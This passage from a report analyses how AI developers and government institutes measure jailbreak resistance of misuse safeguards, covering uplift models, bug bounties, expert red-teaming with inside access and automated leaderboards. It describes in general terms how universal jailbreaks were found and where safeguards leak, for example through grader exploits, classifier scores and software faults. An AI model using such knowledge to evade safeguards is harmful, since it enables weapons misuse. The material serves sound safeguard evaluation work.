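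Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered so far, and Q is the number of requests per day the attacker would make to an unprotected assistant. Without safeguards, r requests would therefore take r/Q days. E(r) is the total extra time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards for all r requests. It varies from person to person, so the full model treats it as a random quantity. The equation means that an attacker who has spent r/Q + E(r) days on the protected assistant is as likely to succeed as one who has spent r/Q days on the unprotected one.

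In this model, safeguards only delay the attacker. They reduce the risk because some people run out of time or patience before they finish.

### An invented example

Suppose a task needs 100 answers and an attacker can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Half of attackers are willing to work for up to 25 days and the other half for up to 60. Attackers who finish the task have a 10 per cent chance of success, and the rest have none. A day here means eight hours of work. These figures are invented, as are the figures below for the time needed to evade safeguards.

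| Safeguards | Days needed | Who finishes | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Everyone | 10% |
| 50 hours of evasion, once | 26.25 | The 60-day half | 5% |
| 50 hours once, plus 3 hours per request | 63.75 | Nobody | 0% |
| A published jailbreak removes both costs | 20 | Everyone | 10% |

The one-time effort of 50 hours adds 6.25 days, just enough to stop the less patient half. A further three hours per request adds 37.5 days and stops the rest. If ten people a year made the attempt and each success killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would be 1,000 a year without safeguards, 500 if the safeguards required only the one-time effort, and zero if they required both. If nobody could succeed without the assistant, these figures would also be the uplift.

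One-time effort is the same for a short project as for a long one, and once somebody has done the work and published the result, nobody else has to. Per-request effort grows with the length of the project. Three hours per request adds more than seven weeks of working days to this task, but less than two days to a task that needs only five answers. A universal jailbreak is so valuable to an attacker because it replaces the effort on every request with a single effort at the start.

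Repairs can partly undo that advantage by forcing the attacker to search for a new jailbreak each time. Suppose each universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and the developer repairs it after three days of use. The attacker then needs seven jailbreaks for 20 days of work. Finding them takes 43.75 days, which again brings the total to 63.75 days. In practice, later jailbreaks might take less time to find because the attacker has learned from the earlier ones, or more time if each repair also closes related weaknesses.

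Some published measurements cover only the cost of getting past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the monetary cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and field, or a statistical lower bound where the search found none. Two models with the same cost could still offer very different levels of protection if a jailbreak lasted for five answers on one and 500 on the other.

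The example also shows that a small change in the inputs can change the result a lot. If each request took 2.5 hours instead of three, the total would be 57.5 days, and the patient half would finish. With a more realistic spread of patience, the result would change more gradually, but it would still depend heavily on how many attackers are willing to continue for months, which a red team can't measure.

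### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and it keeps testing after release. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, restricting access to the model if it can't repair the safeguards in that time.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Attempts start at random times. Soon after release, few have run long enough to succeed, so the risk starts low, then rises and levels off. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant helps everyone as if it had no safeguards. An attacker partway through an attempt keeps their progress, continuing from the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success. Averaging over many runs gives the yearly risk for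 each day before and after the failure.

With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month has time to spare. The delay occurs because attackers still need time to finish their projects after a jailbreak appears, and how long it lasts depends on the settings. In the invented example above, an attacker who starts on the day of the jailbreak finishes in 20 working days, or four weeks, and one who already has 80 of the 100 answers needs only four more days. A one-month response would be too slow to stop either attacker.

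The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, whereas the developer's month starts when it notices the rising risk. That leaves two months for the developer to notice. It would probably discover a jailbreak on a public forum much sooner, but it might never discover a private one. A month may also be too short for repairs. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that jailbreaks found through its bounty and outside red-teaming had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, but did not say how long. A developer can always restrict access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5, but doing so is expensive.

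The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. First, it treats a jailbroken assistant as equal to the unprotected version, which is pessimistic because many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Second, it assumes that an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant, so someone who reached that chance through laboratory practice progresses at the same rate as someone who reached it by asking questions. Third, it assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start. This is the least safe assumption, because a widely reported jailbreak could attract new attackers while the safeguards are down.

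The paper's pseudo-code also seems to double-count the progress an attacker made before the jailbreak. That error would overestimate the risk, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that a month is fast enough with those settings.

### Testing the six assumptions

The uplift model has six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that the errors overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

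The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time. But people who would never have tried may do so once an assistant makes success look achievable. Righetti (2025) allows for this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. For a scenario in which AI becomes a capable laboratory and planning coach, the report doubles the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try to make a virus in a given year. A developer can cover this possibility by assuming a high number of attempts.

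The model also treats attempts as independent, but a shared jailbreak would help every current attacker at once. If the other inputs are right, such correlation does not change the average harm per year. It does make the worst years much worse, which a threshold defined as an average does not reflect.

Another assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This excludes an attacker who gets a usable plan in one evening, a case that Anthropic could not confidently dismiss. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem and accept that this kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Changing the inputs cannot fix this, because the developer would have no time to respond.

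Another assumption in the model is that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This may understate the benefit of safeguards, because the prospect of being reported to the police could deter someone who has plenty of time. It may also understate the danger, because AI could increase the damage from each successful attempt. When Righetti's scenario also includes AI that helps discover new viruses, the estimate rises from 14,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

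The two remaining assumptions concern how the attacker uses the assistant. One is that the attacker makes the same requests in the same order as with an unprotected model, only more slowly. A real attacker could skip the requests that the guards block most reliably and look for those answers in a textbook or on a competitor's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers could shop around in this way. If they do, they spend less effort on evasion than the measurement indicates.

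The other assumption is that the attacker can use only a fixed number of answers a day and gains nothing from having more. This affects how the test is run, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any daily repair had taken effect. The hypothetical developer therefore repairs jailbreaks during the test after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner, because it argues that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If attackers can save answers for later, the test makes the safeguards look much stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for the daily number, but it is hard to see what that would be for an attacker who stockpiles answers.

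The same issue affects the forecast Anthropic made in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In the invented example, an attacker who could use five answers on each of those days would need 100 to 200 days to collect all 100, and would give up. An attacker who could ask all 100 questions at once would need only one such day.

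### How much rests on expert judgement

Red-teaming supplies only one of the model's inputs, the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time attackers would spend and the chance of success without AI. The outline of the safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for these inputs, for the six assumptions and for the assumptions behind the simulation.

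Righetti shows how far apart reasonable estimates can be. Righetti's model covers a lone attacker, or a very small group, trying to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people of various backgrounds by the shares who could make a virus, would try and would escape detection, then applies the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the likely number of deaths. Righetti draws on case studies, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. If AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning the attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. These figures assume no further safeguards.

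The 90 per cent range around the higher estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so the top is about 250 times the bottom. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median for the yearly chance with AI was 0.6 per cent, reasonably close to Righetti's, but their range for deaths was even wider in relative terms, from 550 to 250,000. The similar central estimates are only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers were working from the same sparse history of attacks.

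This uncertainty matters less when a developer compares safeguards with one another. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally with and without a safeguard, so they cancel out. In the invented example, the safeguard that requires a one-time effort halves the risk whether ten or a thousand people try each year. The time attackers are willing to spend does not cancel out, and it determined every result in that example. Still, the model is better for choosing between safeguards than for showing that risk is below an absolute threshold, which the safety case requires.

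Later work outside the companies has similar limits. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical threshold. They work through the calculation for cyberattacks, but with illustrative values they chose themselves. Their evidence is weakest on how much the conditions of a model's release change the harm, which is the part of the calculation that restrictions on access would affect.

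*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks that link an AI system's benchmark scores to the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing one another's, and partly from language models simulating experts. Simulated experts make it easy to fill in many inputs, but they can't replace missing data on what attackers do.

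Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution about conclusions that are sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Their main remedy is to choose pessimistic inputs, but they recognise that a developer who does this for every input risks "crying wolf" and burdening the company for no reason. With ranges as wide as Righetti's, pessimistic choices for several inputs at once could put almost any capable model above the threshold.

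### What developers have published since

No developer appears to have published a risk estimate based on an evasion-cost curve since the paper came out. Anthropic's argument has many of the same elements, including a months-long project, dozens of requests, jailbreaks that work only for a time, and repairs. But Anthropic set no numerical target for its ASL-3 protections, and it still states its conclusions about known weapons in words rather than numbers.

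The forecast of one day in five to ten is the closest that argument comes to an input for an uplift model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic said it knew of no highly effective public jailbreak from the previous six months or more, which is better than the forecast. The report also cites Righetti's work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, but it does not estimate how much of that increase the safeguards remove.

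Anthropic's August 2026 report gives some probabilities for novel weapons. According to thezvi, the company puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor makes an attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. The overall estimates that thezvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten such actors. thezvi considers several of the inputs too low, since Anthropic believes that some states already have such programmes. None of the three probabilities is the chance of getting past the safeguards, so no red-team result could change the total.

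The August report again gives a word rather than a number for the risk from known weapons, where the safeguards matter most. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as less formalised on chemical and biological weapons than on misaligned AI. Without a number, changes in the rating are hard to interpret. When Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, outsiders could not tell whether its estimate had doubled or increased tenfold.

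GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It notes that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards around the model itself and do not fully address access controls or monitoring after release. Among other things, it recommends standard reporting of how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. A developer could report both without estimating how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

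## Timed attempts by human experts

A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a system's safeguards by giving people a target and a reward and timing them. Anthropic has published some of the largest tests of this kind. It paid outsiders to attack several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are central to its ASL-3 protections. British and American government experts attacked some of the same classifiers with far more help from inside the company.

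### Ten questions and no universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test, a two-month bug bounty. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype guards on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous in themselves. They had to find a single strategy that made the model answer all ten. Anthropic explained the system's design to them and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the strategy got the model to answer.

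Language models graded the answers. A helpful-only model first answered each question, and a marking scheme listed the details that recurred in its answers. A grader model then counted how many of those details appeared in what the tester had extracted. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

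Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The company sometimes cites the number invited, but Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants, meaning people who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the safeguards at least three times.

The number of hours is also an estimate. The researchers calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it using a survey of participants, who they warn may have overstated their hours. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the cautious end of that range.

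Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions, even at the half-detail standard. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five, though the most successful tester reached six by combining several reports.

Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault. The system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output guard had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is fair in a test of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

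The passes at the lower standard probably overstate how much information leaked. The best-scoring reports mostly took advantage of the grading, either by making the question milder or by producing answers so long that they earned points by accident. The questions also differed in difficulty, with four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues use the best tester's score to argue that the guards would greatly reduce uplift. They imagine a project with many sequential steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. They present this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a failed step, whereas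 a real attacker could.

The prototype was also far too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The test is therefore good evidence that very strict guards can withstand a couple of months of paid attack, but much weaker evidence about guards that customers would tolerate.

### What zero successes proves

When nobody succeeds, the result still allows for some chance of success, and a standard calculation gives its upper limit. Suppose that n testers work independently and that each has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is:

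(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of zero successes in n attempts falls to 5 per cent. If p were any higher, that chance would be below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

With 183 active participants, the bound is 3/183, or about 1.6 per cent. Using all 405 people invited would give 0.7 per cent, which is too low because most of them barely tested the system.

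If each person who tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of success, another hundred people like the testers would have about an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak. Each person's true chance could be far lower, but the test had too few people to rule out a rate at which the public would soon break the system.

The same reasoning works for hours. If nobody succeeds in T hours, the upper bound on the rate of success is about 3/T per hour. For 4,720 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours of work. This assumes that success is equally likely in every hour, which is unrealistic because people learn as they go.

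The assumption that the results are independent is wrong because testers know many of the same tricks. A well-known trick that doesn't work fails for everyone who tries it, so the 183 results contain less information than 183 separate experiments would. If all the testers had tried the same ideas, they would amount to a single tester, and one failure leaves an upper bound of 95 per cent on the success rate.

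Assuming equal skill is just as unrealistic. Anthropic picked the testers, partly for their ethics, so they were not a random sample of likely attackers. If they had been, differences in skill would matter less, because the bound would apply to the average attacker. Even then, an average can hide a few exceptional people. If one person in 200 could reliably break the system and nobody else could, a random group of 183 would have a 40 per cent chance of containing no such person.

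Testers also put in very different amounts of work. A tester could count as active after sending 15 queries in an hour. If, say, only 40 of the 183 had worked long enough to have a realistic chance, the bound would rise to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a week-long challenge open to anyone. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, gives the rules and results. The safeguards covered chemical weapons, and participants had to get past them on eight questions in order. An automated grader told them whether each answer had passed. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

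No participant cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It considered a second case borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the strategy for some of the others. The remaining two got answers to every question, but not with a single strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

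Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. That is a serious effort for a hobbyist, but someone with weeks to spare could fit in 50 hours by working two hours an evening for 25 days.

A second week would probably have produced more successes, since all four came in the final two days of the seven-day limit. Anyone who ran out of time counts as a failure, including people who started late or had done 30 hours of useful work by the last evening.

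Anthropic's post refers to 339 participants, but this counts only those who got past the first question, so the total number who tried must be higher. Four out of 339 is 1.2 per cent, and one universal jailbreak out of 339 is 0.3 per cent. Both percentages would be lower if they included everyone who failed at the first level.

Together the participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28 per cent of the time. The invited test and the public challenge are therefore compatible with guards of equal strength, despite their opposite results. The comparison is rough because the questions and the guards differed, but it shows that finding one universal jailbreak, or none, is weak evidence of a guard's strength.

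Anthropic points out two advantages that participants had, one of which was immediate feedback from the grader. Real attackers lack this feedback, and participants relied on it heavily. Everyone who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass it, and those who had passed seven needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The winning strategies therefore fell short of the mechanical recipe that Clymer and colleagues require.

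The second advantage was that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have repaired them.

The grader also made mistakes that counted against participants. It refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 per cent of all verdicts. Anthropic re-marked the work of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end, so the errors are unlikely to have changed the number of winners. Most of the successful answers contained less detail than the helpful-only model would have given.

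### The classifiers of January 2026

The prototype's successors had to block far less ordinary traffic, and people broke several of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs that Anthropic put through a bug bounty. All the tests used eight questions about CBRN weapons and roughly the same grading as before. The maximum payment was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

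The main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand attempts. A strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. In the table, a universal jailbreak is a strategy that does this for all eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
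|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One guard that reads the request and the answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two such guards, the cheaper one screening for the other | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Production system of January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The last-generation system had the same basic design as the prototype that had withstood the invited test, but it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. Four people or teams found universal jailbreaks for it and reported taking an average of 27 hours. Less strict safeguards may partly explain why it did worse than the prototype, and attackers had also had more time to study this kind of defence.

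The newest system first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple, low-compute classifier that monitors the protected model's internal activity as it writes. Suspicious exchanges then go to a separate classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

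This is the best result of the four, but the counts are small. If the new system had been as weak per attempt as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence of improvement, because at the old rate the testers would have found about one on average, and none in roughly a third of such tests. Finding none in 1,736 hours also cannot rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many people took part, so the 3/n bound cannot be calculated per participant.

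The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from the invited test, even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16 per cent, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Most attempts would therefore have failed even without safeguards. A large total may reflect thousands of slight variations from one person as easily as thousands of serious ideas. Cunningham and colleagues tried to improve the count by excluding users whose requests the safeguards rarely refused, since some of them may have joined for the free access.

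The third system in the table shows most clearly how a bounty can mislead. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with a great deal of effort and the help of automated tools. Universal jailbreaks may also later be found for the system in the table's last row.

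### A standing offer of $45,000

Since May 2025 Anthropic has also run a permanent bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. According to Anthropic's February 2026 description, the programme pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for less general ones. Approved participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and open an account under a special email address. They get free access to a version of the model set aside for testing, and may use it only to seek answers to eight harmful biology questions. An automated grader decides whether an answer is informative enough. Anthropic can monitor everything participants do and use that data to train its safeguards.

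On average, more than 100 people a month have been active in Anthropic's standing bounty, though Anthropic doesn't define "active" or say how many hours they work. It runs a separate bounty on each new version of its safeguards before making a significant change. Participants in the standing bounty, which previously had no successes, have now found jailbreaks, and by February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

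The top reward has tripled since the invited test, to $45,000. A skilled tester who succeeds in the 50 hours that Anthropic has assumed would earn $900 an hour. In the invited test, Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Professionals with better-paid options have little reason to stay unless they expect to win. The payment rules also affect what testers look for. Those in the invited test could claim a reward as soon as an answer was half as detailed as one given without safeguards, so few had a reason to go further. A later campaign therefore paid 5 per cent more for each answer that was three quarters as detailed.

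Participants have it easier than a real attacker in many ways. They know exactly which questions matter, whereas a novice planning an attack would have to work out what to ask. In the later campaigns, Anthropic also gave them practice questions with marking schemes. They keep their accounts however often they set off the guards, and they face no legal risk.

In other ways, participants face a harder task than a real attacker. They need one strategy that works for every question, while an attacker can use a different one for each. The non-disclosure agreement keeps successful methods away from people who would misuse them, but it also stops honest participants from building on one another's work in public, as hobbyists do with released models. Participants must also hand over their jailbreaks to be paid, whereas an attacker can keep a jailbreak secret.

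Reusing the same eight questions may also make the guards look better over time. Anthropic can train on the participants' attempts, so the guards may become unusually good at recognising those questions and close variants. Anthropic has reduced this problem at least once, by replacing four of the questions before it tested the two newest systems in the table.

### From the tested system to the deployed one

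When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it cited the invited test and the public challenge as evidence, but listed three reasons why those results might not apply to the new protections. The guards it was about to deploy were smaller than the ones people had attacked and had to block fewer harmless requests. Real attackers might need answers that were easier to extract than those in the tests. Attackers also had little experience with classifier guards and would probably improve, though defenders would too.

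In the invited test, more than seven times as many reports passed on the easiest question as on the hardest. The results of a test with eight or ten questions can therefore vary greatly depending on who chooses them. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered, but the most realistic questions are also the ones a company least wants to give to hundreds of strangers.

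Anthropic tried to address the first problem by taking attacks that had succeeded in outside testing of an early version and replaying them against both the well-tested system and the one it planned to release. The well-tested system blocked 93.1 per cent of them and the planned release blocked 98.3 per cent. This suggests that the new safeguards were no weaker against known methods. It is little guide to what attacks people would have found if they had spent thousands of hours on the new system instead, because attackers adapt their methods to the system they are attacking.

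A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. Besides the fault that let extra text through in the invited test, Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs created working jailbreaks during later development and testing. They conclude that companies should test the whole system. A bounty run on a special copy of the model may miss faults that exist only in the public version.

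### Government experts with inside access

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work under agreements with the companies. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave them. The testers could try early versions of the safeguards before release, as well as versions of the model with every level of protection from none to full. They received descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the safeguards should block. They could also see the score the classifier gave each attempt.

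An attacker learns far more from a score than from a refusal. If the guards block two versions of a request, an ordinary user can't tell which came closer to getting through, but someone who sees the scores can keep the better version and improve it. Access to a model without safeguards also helps, because testers can check that a disguised request still gets a useful answer before they try to get it past the guards.

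With this help, the government teams found universal jailbreaks and various other weaknesses before and after release. Several involved disguising the request, the answer or both. Anthropic fixed most of these individually, but it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a simple patch would have left related weaknesses open. Anthropic and the teams were in touch every day at critical stages. Anthropic concludes that bounties bring in many varied reports, while small expert teams are better at finding complicated weaknesses.

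OpenAI made a similar arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025. According to CyberScoop, the company gave the institute unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The institute says its work with the two companies on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

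Ordinary attackers don't have this kind of access, so these teams probably need much less time than they would from outside. But using a jailbreak may take no inside knowledge, and the same method would work just as well for an outsider who found it by luck or persistence. The teams' successes are therefore strong evidence that weaknesses exist, but weaker evidence of how soon an outsider would find one.

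### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two unnamed systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second.

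The increase reflects real progress, which the institute credits to extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's refusal training. But the ratio depends heavily on the first figure. The expert needed only 10 minutes because a publicly known method still worked, whereas the second system required a new one. The ratio also comes from only two systems, both of which the institute chose.

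The measured times also exclude the attackers' preparation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric". Davies says the team had spent two years on this work and built more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. An attack that took this team seven hours could take months for somebody starting from nothing. The fortyfold figure may also understate how much the safeguards improved, since the attackers were probably better equipped the second time.

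Safeguards can vary as much between subjects as over time. On one model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The companies had put most of their effort into biology, where they can also block more requests without annoying many customers. Even within one subject, the institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

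The time the team needed also differed between developers, at about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about 5 hours for others. Since attackers can choose which model to use, the strongest safeguards protect the public only to the extent that models with weaker safeguards are less useful. Safeguards on models with public weights held up even less well, and developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

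More capable models have not necessarily been harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The test scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them. Companies can therefore improve their safeguards, but they can also release a more capable model with weaker protection than the one before.

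By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, and the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The longest time it has published for finding one is about a day's work for a few experts, while participants in Anthropic's public challenge needed 33 hours or more. The systems and rules differed, so this gap only loosely indicates how much skill and inside access help.

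In May 2026, The Star reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

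Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies reported for harms outside biology, so protection against cyber misuse may have improved a lot. It is also slightly less than the seven hours for biology in 2025. The figures don't form a trend because they come from different models and different kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no second edition of the trends report, so no newer pair of measurements has replaced the original comparison.

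The hours human experts spend are also becoming harder to interpret on their own, because automated tools now do more of the search for jailbreaks. Some participants in the invited test already used other language models to help write their attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that government testers had built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined expert testing with more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks.

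## Automated attacks and comparisons between companies

Software can now do much of a red-teamer's work. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new model, and they can send exactly the same attacks to several companies' systems. Results from human testers are harder to compare because two groups never have quite the same skill or patience. Most published comparisons between companies therefore rely on automated tests.

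The testers start with questions that the system should refuse. Software combines each question with one or more types of attack that the testers have collected, and sends the result to the system. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer gives real help. The testers then measure how many requests the system blocked, how many attempts succeeded, or how much money each success cost.

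A system can score well because the questions were easy to recognise or the attacks were out of date. Grading has also become harder because OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal. A reply can therefore begin helpfully but contain nothing dangerous, and a grader that checks only the opening words would count it as a successful attack.

### Anthropic's block rates in 2025

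Before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it measured how often the new classifiers stopped attacks it already knew about. They blocked 99.7 per cent of dangerous questions that the company had altered to make them harder to recognise, and 98.3 per cent of the replayed bounty attacks. Coverage was lower on two public biology benchmarks, which is not necessarily a fault, because the classifiers covered a narrow range of topics and a general biology benchmark contains many questions that a company wants to keep answering.

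Anthropic has since replaced those classifiers, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also illustrate how an average block rate can hide a disguise that often works. Suppose a test uses 100 kinds of disguise equally often. A block rate of 99.7 per cent could mean that each disguise works three times in a thousand, or that 99 never work and one works 30 per cent of the time. An attacker would much prefer the second system, because they could reuse the working disguise for many questions.

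### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI designed its July 2026 leaderboard to find attacks that someone could reuse in this way. Its researchers assembled 360 "attacker goals", 72 for each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, that are dangerous even if the user gives no motive. The other half state a plainly harmful aim.

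FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them, 1,000 chosen at random by software and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Each combination first had to work on at least half of eight questions in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tried those that passed both rounds on all 72 questions, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them. The totals below count attacks that were universal in at least one field.

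| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert had not tailored them to either model. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack, so the gap between companies was not limited to one release.

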